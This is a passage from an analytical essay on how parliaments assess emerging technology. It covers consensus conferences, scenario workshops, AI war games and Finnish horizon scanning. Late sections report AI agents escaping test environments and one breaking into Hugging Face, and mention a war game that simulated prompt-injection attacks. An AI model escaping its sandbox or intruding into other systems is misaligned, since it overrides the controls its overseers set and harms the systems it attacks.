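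By 1995 about 35 per cent of Danes were familiar with the procedure. Sclove adds that in 1991 the European Commission found that Danes understood and supported their national biotechnology policy more than other Europeans did theirs. He attributes this to the conferences and local debates. They may have helped, but the policy was also unusually strict, which gave Danes who were nervous about gene technology good reason to like it.

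Participedia's account suggests why parliament did so little with the reports. Sandy Heierbacher, who directed an American organisation that promotes public dialogue, wrote it in 2001 after interviewing one of the Board's project managers, so its complaints are more convincing than its praise. Reports often reached parliament years before it considered an issue, or a few months after it had decided. Parliament did not usually ask for the studies. The Board's governors picked six or seven projects a year from well over a hundred suggestions, whereas in Germany the parties negotiate the list. Danish members made more use of the expert hearings that the Board could organise at one or two months' notice.

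Joss concluded that public participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace them. He also thought it more likely to work where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. The decisions on gene technology fit this view well, because campaigners, public meetings and opposition parties were already pressing in the same direction. A country without that pressure would not gain its effects by adopting consensus conferences.

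### Who gets to be an expert?

Fifteen people with no background in a subject depend heavily on whoever explains it to them. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) examines this dependence at a May 2003 conference on environmental economics, a field that puts prices on things such as clean air so that governments can compare their value with the cost of protecting them. Blok attended as an audience member, analysed the documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator. He had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he had to infer its reasoning from what it wrote.

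The planning committee drew up a list of possible experts, and the citizens chose from it. Nineteen experts took part. Nine were trained economists, seven of whom specialised in environmental economics. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a sociologist and a representative of a nature conservation group. Denmark had several ecological economists, who are critical of the mainstream approach, and Blok found it odd that none were on the list, though nobody can say whether they would have changed the result.

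The panel sorted its questions into technical and ethical ones. Economists mostly answered the technical questions, and the other experts dealt with ethics. This division protected the economists because it implied that their methods contained no value judgements. In Blok's view, critics who spoke only about ethics were easy to dismiss as vague. The two most effective critics knew the technical side well enough to challenge it on technical grounds. One was a natural scientist who talked about how much is unknown, and the other was the sociologist, who had worked with the surveys that economists use to price nature.

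The sociologist proposed setting the discount rate at zero. Economists use this rate to shrink future costs and benefits. At 3 per cent a year, damage worth 100 kroner in fifty years counts as about 23 kroner today. At zero it counts in full, and much of the usual analysis of long-term problems no longer holds. To answer her, the economists had to discuss which rate was right, and the panel learned that they disagreed. The report included this disagreement, along with some of her other points almost word for word.

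The panel accepted environmental economics as "a useful practical tool", provided that economists stated their uncertainties openly, researchers from other disciplines helped to design and check the studies, and politicians set the goals. The coordinator told Blok that the panel had lost some respect for the economists because they seemed unable to listen, and some of the economists said the same of the panel.

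The parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the report, which the coordinator called unusual and disappointing. Blok attributes this to the government having already committed itself. The year before, it had set up an institute for this kind of analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known critic of environmentalists, and opinion had hardened on both sides. The conference was good by most standards, but its report reached parliament after the parties had made up their minds.

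### Reports with nowhere to go

By 2010, other organisers had used the method in at least 16 countries besides Denmark. Many of them had no parliament behind them.

Britain held its first consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in London in November 1994. Times Higher Education reported that 16 laypeople spent two weekends choosing seven key questions, then debated them with experts for three days in front of an audience and the media. The organisers, the Science Museum and a research council that funds biology, could neither put questions to ministers nor introduce bills in Parliament. The panel gave plant biotechnology qualified support, and its report had no clear effect on legislation. Within five years, a public revolt against genetically modified food had led most British supermarkets to remove it from their own-brand products. The report hadn't prepared the government for this,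 and in 2000 a House of Lords committee was still asking for more public engagement with science.

Sclove's own conference was in an even weaker position. In April 1997 his Loka Institute, a small non-profit, brought a citizens' panel together near Boston to consider telecommunications and the future of democracy. Congress had passed its first major rewrite of telecommunications law in six decades only 14 months earlier and was unlikely to start another. It had also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, the only congressional body whose work might have included reviewing the panel's report. David Guston, a political scientist who evaluated the conference, found that it had little effect on policy. By 2010 Americans had tried European participatory methods at least 16 times, but Sclove acknowledged that Congress was "almost entirely unfamiliar" with them.

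Both conferences seem to have followed the Danish procedure reasonably closely. What they lacked was a politician who needed the answer.

### Small panels, loaded questions and polite neglect

If 2,000 letters bring in 100 to 200 replies, at least 90% of the people invited have dropped out before the selection begins. The Board can balance those who replied by age or occupation, but all of them are willing to give up two weekends and four more days to discuss technology. They may well be more confident or more worried than their neighbours. Sclove concedes that the panel is not a scientific sample.

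Defenders reply that a consensus conference shows what some people conclude after studying a subject, whereas a poll records what people think of a subject they may never have considered. That is a good defence of the panel's arguments, which anyone can judge on their merits, but not of any headline claiming that "the public" wants something. To support that claim, organisers would have to run several panels on the same question and see whether they agreed. The Danish Board later chose to involve more people instead. In September 2009 its World Wide Views project had about 4,000 people in 38 countries discuss global warming on the same day, which gave each of them far less time to learn about the subject than members of a consensus panel have.

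There is less support for doubts about whether laypeople can cope with the material. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, describes a panel whose members included a stockbroker, a furniture maker and a tarot reader. The panel's report "stunned" politicians and officials. Danish panels also wrote reports that specialists had to take seriously.

The organisers' control over the question is a harder problem to answer. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two conferences from 1998, a Swiss one on electricity and a French one on genetically modified crops and food, and concludes that their democratic content depended heavily on how the organisers first framed the issue. Citizens write their questions after reading a background paper that somebody else commissioned, which qualifies the claim in *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen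 and Jæger, 1999) that the citizens set the agenda. The background paper for the 2003 conference opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential, and Blok thinks this helped to steer the panel towards "yes, but", because a flat no would have looked naive. A steering committee that includes opposing interests reduces the problem but can't remove it, since someone has to choose the subject before there is a panel to consult.

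Finally, parliament can thank the panel and do nothing. To some extent it should be free to, because voters can dismiss members of parliament but not members of a lay panel. Joss's conclusion rests on this difference. A duty to reply in public would respect it, and would at least have obliged the environmental policy group to discuss the 2003 report. Another possible remedy is to involve parliament in holding the conference. A parliamentary committee did this in the genetic testing case, so some members had a stake in the result before anyone knew what it was. One success is weak evidence that this works in general, though the British and American failures are consistent with it.

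A report that parliament ignores may still reach the people who make the technology. According to Sclove, the Danish company Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy in the early 1990s after a lay panel condemned designing animals to withstand factory farming but approved of genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. Sclove doesn't say which projects the company changed.

### Citizens' panels on AI

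The method's old timing problem has returned with AI. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, its government asked 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends working out what they wanted Europe to do about AI. EU negotiators had already settled the main contents of the AI Act, the Union's central law on the subject, in December 2023. The panel could hope to influence how officials applied the Act, or what came after it, but it came too late to shape the law itself. Its advice went first to the Belgian government, and no parliament had to reply.

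Companies have also consulted citizens. In late 2023 Meta sponsored a forum, run with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which more than 1,500 people in four countries discussed how AI chatbots should behave towards their users. Meta could act on the answers without waiting for a legislature, or ignore them. The participants were discussing a kind of product that millions of people already used. If the subject had been models that a company had built but not released, only that company could have written the background paper.

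## Can scenario workshops guide choices about a technology nobody has yet?

A scenario workshop brings citizens, officials, experts and businesspeople together to criticise several written futures and then draft a plan of their own. The Danish Board of Technology ran a series of them in 1992, and a ministry carried out part of the resulting plan. But those workshops dealt mostly with technologies that people could already buy. Recent exercises on AI have collected opinions or rehearsed a crisis, and there is little sign that any of them changed a legislature's decisions.

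### From four futures to one plan

At a consensus conference the citizens write the report alone. In a scenario workshop they are one of four groups, alongside policymakers, business representatives and experts, and everyone works on the same plan. Andersen and Jæger (2001), in *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark*, explain the method through the 1992 workshops on urban ecology, which looked for ways to make housing use less energy and water and produce less waste. (Andersen worked for the Board.)

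The organisers need a problem that people already recognise and agree they should act on. The participants must have some power over it, and the important decisions must still be open. The organisers then write the scenarios before anyone meets. For urban ecology they asked who would lead the change, and whether it would come mainly from new equipment or from new habits. A town can save water with programmable taps, for example, or by persuading people to use less. Combining the answers gave four scenarios:

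| | Mainly technology | Mainly people's habits |
|---|---|---|
| **Led by public bodies** | Block of flats | Low-rise, high-density housing |
| **Led by the market and individuals** | Intelligent house | People's solar house |

Each scenario was a two-page story about a family's day in 2010. In the intelligent house story, Knud Hansen rings his kitchen on the way home from work to turn on the heating and have the freezer send a ready-made "eco-meal" to the microwave. He often works at home in front of a screen, which can be lonely, and on Wednesdays the family goes folk dancing. A short analysis followed each story, with figures such as electricity use per person.

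All four households met Denmark's official targets for saving resources and preventing pollution by 2010. The participants could therefore concentrate on how to save resources and who should be in charge, rather than on whether to save them.

A workshop usually lasts two days and has three phases:

1. In the criticism phase, participants say what they like and dislike about each scenario, drawing on their own experience. They may take parts from several scenarios and combine them.
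2. In the vision phase, they use those criticisms to describe a future they want.
3. In the realisation phase, small groups work out how to get there and what financial, organisational, political or technical obstacles they would meet. The whole workshop then ranks the proposals and writes an action plan that assigns responsibility for each one.

The organisers tell participants not to pick a favourite scenario or judge which is most probable, because the workshop is not a forecasting exercise. Many people now turn on their heating by phone, and freezers still don't send food to the microwave, but neither fact counts for or against the workshop. The only fair test is whether the plan was good and whether anyone used it.

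### Who used the plans?

The Board chose four Danish communities of different sizes that already had some experience of urban ecology. Each participant attended two workshops of 20 to 25 people. First, members of the same group from all four communities met, so that an official from one town could learn what had gone wrong in another. Then each community met separately and wrote local plans for energy, water and waste.

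The Board used the results in a national plan for urban ecology, which it presented at a public conference in January 1993. The environment ministry put part of the plan into effect. By this account the workshops directly influenced a ministry, though not parliament. Andersen and Jæger don't say which parts the ministry adopted or whether it had been planning them anyway. The four communities were favourable places to try the method, and the 1992 Rio Earth Summit had just put the subject on governments' agendas. Participants said soon afterwards that they had learned a lot, but nobody monitored the communities in the long run.

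Andersen and Jæger write that the method works best when there is a "customer" who needs the results, and that the main challenge is to make politicians listen.

The European Commission became a partner in developing the method, and in 1998 the Eurocities network adopted it for local discussions of sustainability, according to the Technical University of Denmark's *Scenario workshop methodology*. A later and much larger use had no obvious customer. In spring and summer 2014, PACITA, the EU project that promoted technology assessment, held workshops on technology and the care of older people in ten countries and regions. More than 330 people took part, as Teknologirådet's *Can technology fill the care gap* reports. (Teknologirådet is Norway's technology assessment office.)

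*The Future of Ageing* (Barland, Delvenne and Rosskamp, 2016) describes the three scenarios. In one, the state gives everyone who needs care a standard kit of assistive devices. In another, people receive money and buy care on an open market. In the third, volunteers do much of the work and the authorities coordinate them. The organisers left specific devices out of the framework because care systems differed so much between countries.

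Researchers, care workers, officials, companies and pensioners' organisations criticised the scenarios and wrote recommendations, which PACITA grouped under five headings in a report for policymakers. One heading, "Provide basic care for everyone", was so broad that few governments would openly reject it and none could be shown to have ignored it. Barland and colleagues count the project as a success because it brought together people who had no other place to meet, but they name no law, budget or ministerial decision that followed. PACITA also intended the workshops to train its partners in the method.

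Alarm buttons and sensors were already common in European care in 2014, as were solar panels and water meters in Denmark in 1992. Neither project therefore shows that scenario workshops work for a technology that does not yet exist.

### Is it a mistake to debate what nobody can do?

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann of the Technical University of Darmstadt argues that debating technologies that don't exist can do harm. He was writing about nanotechnology, which by then had attracted a large literature on immortality and mind-reading machines.

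He criticises an argument that starts with an "if" and then drops it. It is reasonable to think that if doctors could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to killing. Some enthusiasts had left out the condition and claimed that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, as if a remote possibility created a duty to act today.

Nordmann's complaint matters to parliaments because he treats ethical concern as a scarce resource. He points out that while ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' moods, and this got too little attention. Parliamentary offices can do only so many studies, so a study of an imaginary technology takes the place of a study of a real one.

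He does not think every concern about the future is speculative. With global warming, he says, the public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real, and the argument did not depend on some unknown capability emerging. He also allows thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes them for foresight.

Rebecca Roache's *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) replied that keeping speculation out of ethics would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the field's most important projects. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning also supports preparing for an unlikely event if it would be bad enough. On its own, though, that reasoning would justify too many studies, because anyone can imagine a bad enough catastrophe. Choosing which ones deserve the time also takes evidence about what is likely.

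A more effective reply is that Nordmann misdescribes how most people use scenarios. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, distinguishes attempts to predict the future from exercises that explore several futures or examine the assumptions behind them. He accepts that prediction can create a false sense of control, and he thinks this strengthens the case for exercises in which a varied group debates whether a future is plausible and desirable.

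Nordmann himself comes fairly close to this position in a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He writes that scenarios are more useful as "proposals for alternative socio-technical arrangements" than as pictures of what is likely to happen. The four Danish households fit that description well. A town could look at the intelligent house and decide it would rather have the solar one.

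An AI model that can break into computer networks is harder to treat as a proposal than the intelligent house, which a town can decide not to build. A parliament may get the model even if it objects, because a company in another country has trained one. Scenarios about frontier AI therefore tend to describe something that happens to the participants. Nordmann would object that this makes technology look like a force of nature, when people decide to fund and build it. He has a point, but only a legislature with some power over those people can act on it.

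### When the "if" comes true quickly

Two of Nordmann's own examples now allow a test. One is a set of workshop minutes on devices that let paralysed people communicate through brain signals. Users had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the minutes suggested that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought that extrapolations like this turned an "if" into a virtual assurance. In 2023, two Californian teams reported implants that turned patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. The minutes were too optimistic, but anyone who had used them for planning would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed them. (Nordmann also insisted that such devices do not read thoughts, and he is still right. The implants pick up signals for moving the mouth and tongue.)

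His other example is machine intelligence. In 2007 he said it "remains incredible", and he listed the criminal responsibility of machines among the questions that people were raising too early. It is no longer too early to ask who should answer for what a machine does. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

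Judging Nordmann only by the predictions that came true would be unfair, because his list also includes immortality and an age of abundance produced by molecular factories, neither of which has arrived. A parliament that had taken the whole list seriously in 2007 would have wasted much of its effort. He was right that speculation needs evidence, though he misjudged which item had the best prospects.

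The objection is weakest where a capability can arrive faster than a legislature can respond. Nordmann describes a strategy of waiting until a problem appears, as the toxicity of nanoparticles eventually did, and then dealing with it. That suited embryo research, which moved slowly enough for Britain to spend six years on its Act. If a parliament waits for a problem with AI to appear, the next problem will probably arrive before it starts work on the first.

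His advice is better than that of many of his critics when a company has developed a capability but not released it. He says people should "find out precisely what new capabilities" they might face before discussing what a new technology would mean. A workshop can't find this out about an unreleased model.

### What AI exercises have asked of legislators

Ojanen and colleagues' study of European AI policy used a Policy Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers each time, which tends to bring their answers closer together. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements and the reasons behind them. The researchers tested their questions at a meeting in Brussels in October 2023 and invited 203 experts the following April. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12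 answered both. New participants could join in the second round, and none of the participants saw the first round's results in detail, so the study was closer to two linked surveys than to a discussion in which people could change their minds.

In the first round, respondents judged how likely and how desirable various developments were. About four in five thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Eighty-six per cent wanted strong global institutions for AI by 2030, but only 28 per cent expected them. Nearly half wanted governments to severely restrict the development of ever larger models for safety reasons, but very few thought this would happen. In the second round, 80 per cent opposed continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself, though only one of the 19 respondents came from industry.

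Many respondents supported citizen participation in their written comments, but it came last when they had to rank their priorities. Some of the panel shared Nordmann's suspicion of distant futures and said they worried more about the near term than about AI as a threat to human existence. The Collingridge dilemma appeared in comments on the EU's AI Act. Many people thought the law was rushed even though it took years to draft, but waiting might let the market settle into an unsafe state.

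Only five people in each round worked for the European Commission or Parliament, and the study reports no decision that it influenced. The panel's idea of better enforcement was, above all, more money and staff for the authorities. Then, in 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Ojanen and colleagues fear could take away some of the tools those authorities need. The package became law in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

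On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a war game for two US House committees, one on homeland security and one on China. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) describes the subject as attacks on American infrastructure by a China with AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially strong at hacking. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that members and their staff worked through a crisis over Taiwan. The attackers stole credentials, disrupted logistics and spread false information. In the last scenario they used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker.

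Nordmann would have little objection to this war game. In his later paper, he praises rehearsals of this kind, such as pilots practising for engine failure and firefighters preparing for an airliner hitting a nuclear plant, because versions of these events have happened before. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos in April. Representative Michael McCaul said that members had already received extensive briefings on it and that China was "three to five months behind us", in remarks collected in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). Members therefore considered what would happen if a rival obtained an existing capability. They were not asked to imagine a capability that no one had, or to choose between ways of governing one. Nobody seems to have credited the exercise with producing a bill, a vote or a formal request.

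Other exercises are even further from a legislature's work. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series, Day After AGI, about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). The players act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend what the government should do. That may be good practice for the executive, but no player has to find a majority or draft a law.

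*Parliamentary AI Futures*, which was generated by AI for parliaments, offers five short scenarios for 2040. In two of them, parliaments adopt AI and things go well. In the other three, parliaments fail to act or adapt, and either they lose power to the executive or to technology companies, or the world divides into countries with advanced AI and countries without it. Members of parliament who read these scenarios will see at once which answer they are supposed to give. The Danish organisers avoided this problem by having all four households meet the same targets, which made it possible to prefer any of them. The five scenarios also hardly cover what parliaments might do about AI, because they focus on how it affects parliaments.

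Events had a more visible effect on Congress than any of these exercises. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were negotiating an AI safety bill, and that people who knew about the talks said the resignation had largely prompted it. In November, 26 members of the House founded a caucus on AI safety. In their press release, they cited the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's admission that its models had also broken out of test environments.

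This comparison somewhat understates the war game's influence, because politicians would rather justify a bill by a real break-in than by role-play, even if the role-play had helped them understand the break-in. The warnings did not produce a law quickly either. Later in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

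## How well does horizon scanning see what is coming?

Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of developments that may later need a decision. A scan is one way to choose the subject of a scenario workshop. Finland's parliament has published unusually detailed scans since 2013. They have been fairly good at picking technologies that went on to progress, but less good at ranking them. Neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI models, had no entry in the first list of 100 technologies but were at the top of the second list five years later.

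### From a news link to a score

Most scans have four steps. The organisers gather signals, meaning early reports that something may be changing. They discard the trivial ones and group the rest. Experts then score each item for how likely it is and how much it would matter, and the organisers pass the results to a body that can act on them.

Finland's parliament has had a permanent Committee for the Future since 2000. The committee rarely handles bills, so it mostly has to persuade other committees and ministries. Jyrki Kasvi, the member then in charge of technology assessment, complained in his foreword to Kuusi's *Technology Assessment* (2005) that parliament usually noticed technologies too late to influence them. Finns had used mobile phones and e-mail daily for more than ten years before parliament received a bill on the security of electronic communication.

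In 2012 the committee commissioned a scanning method. EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*, named after the method, lists three full rounds, in 2013, 2018 and 2026. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022), in *Radical Technology Inquirer*, explain the 2018 round step by step. (Three of the four designed the method. One of them, Ville Vähämäki, is a member of parliament who chaired the subcommittee that asked for it.)

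1. Volunteers in a Facebook group post links to news of scientific and technical breakthroughs. The group had up to 2,600 members, and the organisers kept 1,600 links that 213 people had suggested.
2. The organisers sort the links into 100 technologies, each defined by what it would let people do. Each needs a recent breakthrough or clear signs of spreading, and must be able to mature by 2037. They settled on exactly 100 because the number is easy to communicate.
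3. They grade each technology's maturity from 1 (a research team has published a theoretical model) to 7 (competing products are selling and demand is rising).
4. They score its possible impact in 20 areas of life, such as passenger transport, health care and power structures. The only scores are 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Five points stand for an effect worth about 20 to 200 euros per person a year, or 10 to 100 hours of a person's time. Twenty points mean that the expected transformation of that area cannot happen without the technology.
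5. They add up the 20 impact scores and multiply the total by the maturity grade.
6. Eighty-eight outside experts criticise the work in 12 workshops. The organisers revise it, and the committee receives a ranked list.

Neural networks ranked first with 955 points, which is their total impact score of 191 multiplied by a maturity grade of 5. They scored 20 for impact in each of four areas: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. Driverless cars and trucks came second with 670 points.

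The formula uses maturity in place of a separate score for likelihood. This is reasonable for products close to market but puts early-stage technologies at a disadvantage. A technology that existed only as a theoretical model (maturity grade 1) could not have reached the top ten on the 2018 list, even with the maximum 20 points in all 20 areas. Its impact total and final score would both have been 400, and the tenth technology had 515.

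The formula also favours technologies that affect many areas. Cloud computing, which has modest effects in most areas, scored 399, while curing and preventing dementia scored 132. Linturi and colleagues designed it this way with the internet of 1993 in mind, which would have looked useful in almost every area without being indispensable in any. But a technology that mattered only for safety and security could never score more than 140, however dangerous it was.

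The points also don't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Ray guns earned a point in logistics because they "can efficiently disturb traffic". The committee can therefore use a high rank as a reason to look at a technology, but not to decide whether to promote or restrict it.

### What became of the 2013 list

The first list used an older formula, which gave double weight to maturity and added points for scientific interest and commercial research. *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist 2015, English edition) reports that four people made 2,000 impact judgements face to face. A separate Finnish ranking also counted national know-how and access to export markets, because the committee was looking for business opportunities as much as for dangers. Every technology was supposed to be available by 2020.

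These are some of the entries, with their places in the worldwide ranking:

| Technology | Rank in 2013 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented reality glasses | 4 | Smart glasses sold in the millions by 2025, mostly without a display |
| Self-driving car | 10 | A driverless taxi service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and spread slowly |
| Rapidly cheapening solar energy | 11 | Solar became one of the cheapest sources of new electricity |
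| Pattern recognition | 25 | Software matched people on a standard image test by 2015 |
| Speech recognition and translation | 29 | Both became ordinary functions of a phone |
| Large-scale battery storage | 51 | Grid batteries became a major industry |
| Predictive analytics | 66 | Machine learning, its main method, became the basis of modern AI |
| Trains in vacuum tubes | 97 | The best-known company closed in 2023 |

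The list was clearly right about solar energy. It also correctly predicted smart glasses and driverless cars, but expected them too soon. Some of its rankings look odd now, such as grid batteries coming 45 places below gamification, the use of game-like rewards in work and teaching.

The AI entries were scattered across the list. Linturi and colleagues mentioned machine learning under "open data and big data", which ranked second, but only as one of several techniques for handling large amounts of information. Yet in autumn 2012, as the committee was starting work on the method, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The scanners listed several uses of the new technique but missed what those uses had in common.

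Three years later the committee had the list checked. Linturi (2016), in *Technological change 2013–2016*, found that 18 of the top 25 technologies had made significant progress. He also graded the progress of all 100, with five as the best grade he gave, and averaged the results by rank:

| Rank in 2013 | Average progress by 2016 |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

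The order is right, but Vähämäki's foreword overstates the result when it concludes that the model can predict how fast technologies will progress. Linturi was grading his own list. The formula had already rewarded technologies that were close to market and attracting investment, which should move faster anyway, as he partly concedes. He also took much of his evidence of progress from news links that the volunteers had posted, which makes a technology with good publicity seem to be advancing. Vacuum trains got a four because a company was building a test track in California, though their original rank of 97 was the better guide.

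The review did find some omissions. More than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Linturi proposed adding general AI and "verbots", robots that can talk and write. Those were good suggestions, but he also proposed more than a dozen other new subjects, including indoor farming and small fuel cells.

A later comparison is less flattering. Linturi and colleagues measured how far the technologies behind each of the 20 areas had advanced between 2013 and 2018, and education with its exams and qualifications came 19th. They blamed entrenched institutions. From late 2022, students could get a chatbot to write their essays, and schools had to rethink how they tested people whether the institutions were ready or not. (The comparison was shaky anyway, because the scoring method had changed completely in between.)

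Vähämäki warned in 2013 that the list would "most certainly be wrong" within a year and needed continuous updating. The next full list came five years later, and the one after that came eight years later. The committee therefore had no new full ranking while generative AI went from research papers to mass use.

Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used generative AI for much of the work on the latest list, in *Societal transformations 2026*. In 2022 Linturi and colleagues had rejected using AI for the scoring because they expected it to be weak at understanding social needs. By 2024 the committee was paying for a trial. The new report has more than 2,000 pages of appendices, written mainly for AI systems so that members of parliament can ask a chatbot questions instead of reading them. It is too early to check the ranking against events.

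### Do experts get the dates right?

The Finnish reviews measured progress, not whether things happened on time. Linturi and colleagues compare their scoring to the work of Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who studies forecasting. But Tetlock's forecasters give a probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, so anyone can calculate their accuracy afterwards. That isn't possible with the Finnish scores, because they contain no probabilities.

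Delphi surveys usually ask for dates. Japan has the longest record. Its government has surveyed thousands of experts about every five years since 1971, and later checked what happened. By the organisers' own count, roughly two thirds of the developments the early surveys asked about had fully or partly come about within a few decades. That rate also depends on how ambitious those developments were.

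In 2019 the conservation scientist William Sutherland and colleagues looked back at 15 little-known issues they had picked in a horizon scan ten years earlier. Several, including microplastics and laboratory-grown meat, had become widely known. This is encouraging, though they were checking their own list.

Experts can be badly wrong about dates in both directions, even within one survey. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers, in a single round rather than a Delphi, when machines would manage various tasks. The typical answer for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was about six years, but in 2022 the fastest robots managed only 30 to 40 garments an hour, which is slower than a shop assistant. The typical answer for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian students, was about 34 years.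 An AI system had solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 contest within weeks of it taking place.

The wording of the question also affected the forecasts a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the respondents gave a 50% chance that it would happen within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation, the figure was 122 years, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

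Predicted dates also vary with who is asked. *Foresight for our circular economy society*, a report from Finland's innovation agency, Business Finland, compares answers from Japan and Finland to the same questions. The Finns expected most developments in farming, cities and the environment earlier than the Japanese did, while the Japanese expected many in computing and materials earlier. Some of the difference may be real, since a technology can reach one country first. But a parliament planning legislation around an expert's date should treat it as a rough guess, and put more trust in predictions of what is coming than of when.

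### Chile puts brain data in the constitution

Chile's Senate has a committee on the challenges of the future, and it took one subject all the way into the constitution. Guido Girardi, a senator and doctor who led the effort, worked with Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University in New York. Yuste campaigns for "neurorights", legal protection against the misuse of devices that record or alter brain activity. The committee did not have to score the subject against 99 others. (The Finnish scanners had done so in 2013, and ranked the monitoring of thoughts 45th.)

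Senators introduced the constitutional amendment in October 2020, and it took effect on 25 October 2021. It says that science and technology must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislation to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

No consumer device could read detailed thoughts in 2021, and none can now, but companies were already selling headsets that record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Girardi, by then out of the Senate, bought one from the American company Emotiv. The company kept his recordings, and he could not export them without paying for a better account, so he went to court. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour, ordering Emotiv to delete his brain data and the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

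The amendment was useful within two years, but in a case about a company keeping a customer's data, a more ordinary purpose than its supporters had in mind. The court also relied on the right to privacy and on an older law about research on human beings, so Girardi might have won without the amendment.

That fits the complaint of Alejandra Zúñiga-Fajuri and other Chilean legal scholars, who argued in 2021 that the constitution already protected mental integrity and private life, and that the new rights rested on confused ideas about the mind. Joseph Fins, an American doctor and ethicist, worried that rules keeping technology out of people's brains could obstruct research on patients with severe brain injuries, who cannot consent but might benefit most.

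Chile also legislated in an odd order. Congress had still not passed the bill meant to supply the details of the new protection when the Supreme Court ruled, and it did not replace the general law on personal data, which dated from 1999, until 2024. A modern data law would have given Emotiv's customers clearer rights than a sentence in the constitution, but would have met more resistance because it would have affected nearly every company in Chile. Hardly anyone there made money from brain data in 2021. As with Denmark's ban on genetic testing by insurers, legislators found it easy to act early because almost nobody had to give anything up.

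### When a warning has nobody to answer it

Finland's scans have led to action less visibly. In *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, Linturi and Kuusi (2019) set out to identify 100 legislative objectives alongside the 100 technologies. Linturi and colleagues report that experts have cited the results in many committee hearings, that the Committee for the Future refers to them regularly, and that Helsinki has used them in city planning. They don't name a law that came from the scans, and two of the four helped draft the committee's statements. Finland's Board for Gene Technology gave a more independent sign of demand when it asked the committee whether it had looked at the subject since 2018. The committee published an update in 2020.

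A German example shows how little a correct warning can achieve. On 3 January 2013, the federal government sent the Bundestag an analysis of a pandemic caused by an imaginary virus, "Modi-SARS". The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the analysis. In the scenario, a coronavirus passes from wild animals to people in Asia, and travellers bring it to Germany. It returns in several waves over three years before there is a vaccine. Masks, gloves and disinfectant run short.

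Seven years later, COVID-19 followed much of this outline, though the real virus was far less deadly and a vaccine came sooner. German hospitals ran short of protective equipment, and the country had no national reserve of it. In June 2020, the government decided to create one.

This was a risk analysis of a pandemic, a familiar kind of disaster, rather than a scan for new technologies, so members of the Bundestag had even less excuse to find it far-fetched. But it estimated that such a pandemic would occur once in 100 to 1,000 years, which gave politicians little reason to hurry. The law required the government to report on such risks every year but did not require the Bundestag to reply. Disaster protection in peacetime is also mainly the job of Germany's 16 states, so the Bundestag could reasonably assume that somebody else would deal with the risk.

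TAB, the Bundestag's technology assessment office, has since tied a scan more closely to the parliament it serves. In 2023 it started the Resilience Radar to look for trends that could endanger critical infrastructure and ways to make that infrastructure more robust. The first report covered energy, agriculture and food, and transport. Grunwald explains that such risks had become much more prominent after the pandemic and Russia's attack on Ukraine.

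The radar has an advantage over the pandemic analysis because TAB has a standing client, the Bundestag's research committee, which can order a full assessment if the radar shows a worrying trend. But the committee doesn't have to, and Grunwald names no measure that has followed from the radar so far. TAB also began scanning for threats to infrastructure only after two of them had arrived.

### Scans follow the news

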